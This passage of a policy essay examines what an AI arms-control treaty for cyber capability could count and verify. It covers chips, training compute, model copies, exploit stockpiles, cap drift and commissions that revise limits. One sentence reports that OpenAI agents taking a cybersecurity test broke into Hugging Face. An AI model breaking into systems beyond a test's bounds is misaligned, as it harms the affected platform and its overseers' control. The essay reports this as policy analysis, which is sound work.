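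The index is too rough to serve as the limit itself. Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower when Epoch's staff graded both models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). If models with the same index can differ this much at research, they may differ as much at hacking. The floor would then overcount some harmless models, as the treaties overcounted some missiles.

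*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a verified score below a limit would not prove that the limit addresses the danger. A type rule could be useful for deciding which models need stronger security or closer monitoring, but it could not restrict what a model below the limit might do.

### Chips and training runs

AI chips, which only a few companies can make, have more in common with missile launchers than any other candidate. To count different chips together, negotiators would need a common unit. One option is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

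total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. If it can perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, it scores the same, so the higher speed on shorter numbers doesn't raise its score. A treaty could also count each chip as a fraction or multiple of a reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. Ten thousand chips with half the H100's performance would count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Neither measure takes full account of memory speed, which can matter more when a chip runs a finished model than when it trains one.

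*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a group of chips could be before outsiders lost track of it. It cites data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a single study, and a government that hid its chips carefully might conceal more.

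That may be good enough for finding places that could train a leading model, but an attack needs far fewer chips. The fastest Zero Energy run cost about $50. At $2.50 per chip per hour, $50 would rent one chip for 20 hours, or about four chips for the length of the run. A site with just under 10,000 chips, small enough for satellites to miss, could then run about 2,500 such attacks at once. The real number depends on the chips and on how efficiently the model uses them, but this estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high for such a site to be harmless.

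Chips are the easiest of the candidates to count, but they are a poor measure of cyber capability because a chip count does not show which models a government has or how well they can hack. A cap on chips would be most useful for limiting how many large models a country can train, or how many attacks it can run at once.

Daley's proposal to treat large training runs as a warning would need a threshold, and there is little agreement on where to set one. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to prohibit training above a set amount of computing, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The loosest limit allows a thousand times as much computing as the strictest.

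None of these numbers marks the point at which a model can break into a network. Developers can improve a model after its main training run, and one of the proposals sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this later work. They can also copy the finished model as easily as any other file. A count of declared runs would therefore not show how many copies existed or how dangerous they were.

### Copies running at once

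The number of copies of a model matters because the copies can attempt the same attack in parallel. If a model succeeds at Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five copies succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. With ten copies it is 97 per cent. The advantage would be smaller on a defended network, where the first failure might alert the security team.

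A copy is still a poor unit to count. A single copy with 50 million tokens may achieve more than several that stop at 2.5 million. The owner can also start or shut down copies in minutes, so an inspector who counted them one day would learn little about how many were running the day before. Warhead numbers could not change as quickly, because adding or removing warheads took a crew and enough time for an inspector to notice.

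Continuous monitoring might help. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the data passing between AI chips and check it against what the owner had declared. These devices might identify which model was running and how much computing it used, but engineers have yet to build and test many of the parts. The proposal also covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months. If governments could install this equipment, they should limit how much computing a restricted model uses rather than the number of copies.

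### Stockpiled exploits

An inspector cannot see how many exploits a state has, though exploits seem the most direct thing to count because states store them for use in attacks. A state that shows an exploit to a rival also lets the rival use it or defend against it. Counting each exploit as one would also treat an exploit that works on every modern phone the same as one that works on an obsolete printer.

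Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, propose a way to reduce stockpiles without revealing them. They expect that states have often found some of the same flaws. A flaw that a rival also knows is less useful for an attack and still endangers the state's own computers, so both sides may be willing to have it repaired. Their system would find these shared flaws in four steps:

1. Each state describes every flaw in a standard format that gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the faulty part of the code.
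2. It converts each description into a hash, a fixed-length code that will match another state's code if the descriptions are identical.
3. The states' computers compare the codes using multi-party computation, a method that produces a joint result without revealing what each side entered.
4. Each state learns which of its own flaws at least one other state also has, but not which state. It can then decide whether to tell the manufacturer.

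In a simulation with five states and up to 500 flaws each, the comparison took about 31 minutes. The estimated time for 15 states with up to 1,000 flaws each was about eight hours. Both would be fast enough for a weekly check by governments. A bigger problem is that two experts may describe the same flaw differently, and the system would then miss the match.

The system is also designed to hide the number a treaty would cap. States fill their lists with random dummy entries so that others cannot see how many are real. A state also does not have to enter its whole stockpile, and it would probably hold back the exploits it valued most.

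AI could make such a system both more useful and less effective. Suppose two states each find a random 20 per cent of the flaws in a widely used piece of software. On average, a fifth of each state's stockpile will also be in the other's. If AI helps both find 50 per cent, the shared portion rises to half, or higher if similar models tend to find the same flaws. But AI could also help the states quickly find replacements for the exploits they gave up. ExTRUST could help remove known flaws from circulation, but it could not enforce a limit on how many a state holds.

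### The candidates compared

| What the treaty would count | Visible from outside? | Slow to build? | Hard to copy? | Tested in the open? | Potency per item bounded? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through missile flights | Yes, by tests and treaty limits | A cap |
| Models above a set cyber score | No | New models are, improved versions may not be | No | No | No | Deciding which models need extra controls |
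| AI chips in a common unit | At large sites | Yes | Yes | Chip speed is easy to test, hacking ability is not | No | Limiting the scale of training and use |
| Declared large training runs | Mostly, while under way | Yes | The run is, the finished model is not | No | No | Early warning |
| Copies running at once | No | No | No | No | No | Little, unless inspectors can monitor the chips |
| Stockpiled exploits | No | Less so with AI | No | No | No | Finding shared flaws to repair |

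None of the five candidates has a known maximum potency per item, so none can provide the worst-case limit that made crude missile counts useful. Combining them would help with some of the other gaps. A treaty could use chip counts to find large data centres, require their owners to declare training runs, and then apply a type rule to the resulting models. Such a treaty would still miss a stolen or published model running on a few chips.

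### Most of what a treaty would count is civilian

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to count AI as a weapon, because the same chips and models do civilian work. A supporter of limits can reply that missile treaties also counted carriers rather than their effects. START I counted even empty silos. Negotiators needed to know what a launcher could hold, but not what it held on a particular day.

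The reply shows that a treaty can sensibly count something with harmless uses, but it doesn't address the burden a limit would impose. When START I overcounted American warheads, that burden fell on the armed forces. A limit on chips or general-purpose models would also burden hospitals, schools and businesses, including those that use AI to defend their own networks. A government might accept that to prevent a disaster, but it would want much better evidence that the limit worked.

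SALT II's rule for tankers offers a possible compromise. The treaty exempted tankers from the count only if a visible change showed that they could not do a bomber's job. Filters that refuse dangerous requests would not meet this standard when the developer can turn them off, as happened in the Zero Energy tests, because the model would keep the underlying capability.

Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model itself would be more like removing a bomb bay. In October 2026 AISI reported on an attempt to do this with biological models by filtering their training data. The method was effective, but further training could undo it. Cyber skill would probably be even harder to leave out, because a model must find a flaw in a program before it can help repair it.

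## Can an agreed proxy keep its meaning while AI improves?

Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and the Air Force has never deployed it with more than three warheads. A limit on its silos therefore allowed about as many warheads in 2020 as in 1980. AI developers get more capability from the same computing power every year, so a fixed treaty limit on computing power could permit more capable AI over time.

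### How quickly a fixed cap drifts

The cost of running a model has fallen especially fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

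None of the five tests involved hacking. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, the $50 attack on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $4 after a year and 30 cents after two. The true rate could be quite different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins.

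Most proposals would cap the computing used for training, which has its own rate of drift. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests from different years on a single scale, and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer can then reach last year's capability with a sixth of the computing:

effective cap after t years = original cap × 6ᵗ

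An older forecast by CNAS, a Washington think tank, implies a slower rate. CNAS expected the cost of training a model of a given capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. The table shows both rates. Its last column follows a hypothetical training run that needs 60,000 chips when the treaty is signed.

| Years after signing | Effective cap at fourfold a year | Effective cap at sixfold a year | Chips needed for the same result, at sixfold |
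|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | about 1,670 |
| 3 | 64 | 216 | about 280 |

If AI training becomes six times more efficient each year, a fixed computing cap will permit after two years what once needed 36 times as much computing, and after three years 216 times as much. After one year, when the training run needed only 10,000 chips, satellites could no longer reliably find it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less computing, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. They expect chip tracking to hold up better, because inspectors could follow each chip from the factory.

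The sixfold rate may overstate the drift for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public methods from 2019 to 2025 at a very small scale, up to 10¹⁹ operations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. A cap far below the frontier might therefore keep its meaning for longer, but it would also restrict many more developers.

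A cap on tested skill would also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. METR defines a time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, a looser standard than AISI's 80 per cent. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a treaty set its cap at 54 hours to leave room for growth, developers would reach it at that rate in under four months, quite possibly before the parties had ratified the treaty.

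The pace of AI progress can change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Progress may have sped up again since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A treaty commission would need this kind of evidence to set its next limit, and a company or government would be even less willing to show it to a rival.

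### Why training compute is a weak guide

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

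Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left this year's Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported a California AI law, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

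In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶. The correction is fair, but a threshold that only the strongest few exceed would still leave out models that can do serious damage.

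A lower threshold covers more models, and the number above any fixed threshold grows as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Cheaper computing is therefore a reason to raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination, and updating it as the technology changes.

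OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss has an advantage over compute. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same computing, the loss falls and the limit registers the improvement. But Kaplan points out that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's article that show how much this matters:

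| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points. Developers could also change a model's loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Anthropic warns that a limit on loss would push work towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Similar substitution happened under the naval treaties.

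Even a count of chips can lose its meaning over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from things like memory and the connections between chips. A treaty that measured chips only by computing speed would have understated that year's growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of about 1.8.

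### A pause that gets harder to verify

Drift can undermine an agreement even if both countries stop improving their models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop research on capabilities and continue research on safety, but each keeps adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same. What changes is how quickly the follower could close it by cheating:

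1. The follower restarts in secret. It advances through its own research and by adopting methods the leader has already developed. There is less to adopt as the gap closes, so at the start of the pause it needs 12 months to catch up.
2. Later in the pause it has more chips to work with. It needs 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.
3. Monitors detect cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. If the follower needs w months to catch up, the chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−m × w).
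4. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A detected cheat ends up in the race. With a detection chance p, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p, which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32 per cent. That requires m × w to be at least 0.383.
5. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month.

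At that rate of monitoring, w must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that threshold at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
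| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and describes the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are sensitive to those inputs, and with the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario that inspired the model, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the model, being overtaken is also decisive, although in the main example a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. The standard for deterrence is low, since at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

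So the figure of 18.9 months deserves little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth in computing power, whatever values the two governments hold. A pause that also froze the number of chips would remove this cause, though better algorithms developed in secret could still shorten the window. The model also shows why two governments should not use the visible gap between their best models to judge how much time they would have to respond.

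### Two attempts to keep a threshold current

Computer export controls are the closest thing to a track record. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export those above a threshold. For military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the threshold rose like this:

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
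|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 95-fold in just over six years, or about twofold a year. The US government left it unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in thirty months. By then ordinary products were catching up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as a supercomputer that the US government classed as a weapon. Congress had slowed revisions by requiring six months' notice before a higher threshold took effect, and it cut the notice period to 60 days in 2000. That December the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the measure was out of date, partly because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together. The government replaced MTOPS with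 a different measure in 2006.

These revisions kept the rule enforceable but changed its meaning. A computer useful for designing nuclear weapons in 1995 was just as useful in 2002, when anyone could buy it. The government raised the threshold because it could no longer control the machines below the new one. An AI treaty would face the same pressure to raise its threshold, since a model or chip that was rare at signing might be widely available a few years later.

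The controls of October 2022 had a different weakness. They restricted an AI chip if it had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a connection of exactly 600. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection of 400. It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

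The United States closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition on connections and added one on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. Without the density condition, a company could have split one restricted chip into several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a new lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 calculated far more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which made it well suited to running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, then agreed to let sales resume that summer.

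Nvidia planned a new chip around the rule's published number, as any seller would, and took about a month to offer it. Revising the rule took a year, even though one government could do it on its own. Under a treaty, the country that benefited from the gap would also have had to agree to close it.

### How the treaties updated their rules

Arms control treaties left this work to standing commissions. The Standing Consultative Commission, set up in 1972, met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. It could settle how to apply SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, but the two governments had to agree on every decision.

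One of its cases concerned a proxy in the missile defence treaty, which banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw a Soviet air-defence radar tracking such missiles during flight tests. It raised the matter in the commission in 1975, and the activity soon stopped, but the two sides did not agree on what the phrase meant until 1978. That three-year delay was tolerable because a missile defence system takes many years to build. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about 1,000-fold.

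START I gave its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission more power. The commission could decide how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon, and could change technical details without a formal amendment if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. The parties updated their data on each type of missile every six months. The 5 per cent test for new types worked well with this arrangement because the parties could use it to determine when a missile had changed enough to need a new entry.

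The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group could add new types of equipment to the treaty's lists. The treaty stated that these updates were not amendments, so no parliament had to ratify the addition of a new tank. But the group only had to decide whether a vehicle was a tank, not how good it was.

An AI commission could easily update a list of models in the same way. Changing the score at which a model becomes restricted would be harder, because that score determines which companies may sell their products and which governments lose access to them. Under START's rule, such a change would have needed an amendment because it would have affected substantive rights.

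### Building the revisions into the treaty

One solution is to schedule the changes at signing. START I phased in its cuts over seven years, and an AI treaty could lower its compute cap by a factor of six each year. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The schedule would help even if it were somewhat inaccurate. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the scheduled cap would be too loose by a factor of (10 ÷ 6)³, or about 4.6, after three years, while a fixed cap would be too loose by a factor of 1,000. If algorithms improved only fourfold a year, the scheduled cap would be too strict by a factor of about 3.4 after three years. But a falling cap would restrict only new training, not models that developers had already trained legally.

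Regular joint testing would let the parties correct the schedule, but the tests would have to be frequent. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple between six-monthly reviews like START's, but grow by only about a fifth between monthly ones. Monthly testing would also give each government many more chances to learn about the other's models and weak points, which is the conflict between inspection and secrecy that worries Daley.

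Short expiry dates would prevent governments from relying on a limit that no longer meant much. SALT I ran for five years and New START for ten, with an extension of five. At sixfold a year, a fixed compute cap would drift by a factor of almost 8,000 in five years, so an AI limit might need to lapse after a year unless both sides renewed it. Gan's model suggests that a short pause would also protect the leader. If the pause ends before the follower could catch up, the leader will restart before a secret programme can overtake it. At the start of Gan's example, this holds for any pause shorter than 12 months. Later renewals would have to be shorter as the catch-up time fell.

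The main objection is that each revision reopens the bargain. The talks to replace SALT I took more than six years, and the Senate never voted on the resulting treaty. The parties to the CFE Treaty signed an adapted version in 1999 that replaced the ceilings for the two alliances with national ones. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. They were using ratification as leverage in a dispute that was not about the new ceilings. Governments would have that leverage every year if a treaty needed annual renewal.

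The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a partial solution. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers, and the change binds all of them without ratification. In a treaty between two rival powers, neither could outvote the other, so they would have to agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. They could have the limit tighten automatically, which would leave the country that wants a looser limit to persuade the other. If the limit instead lapsed automatically, either country could end it by refusing to talk.

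Negotiators could also write a formula for the cap into the treaty and leave a commission to supply the latest measurement of progress. Governments might accept this more readily at the start, before they know whom the formula will favour. But the parties could still fight over the estimate of algorithmic progress, as they once did over the seismic correction, because a higher estimate would mean a stricter cap.
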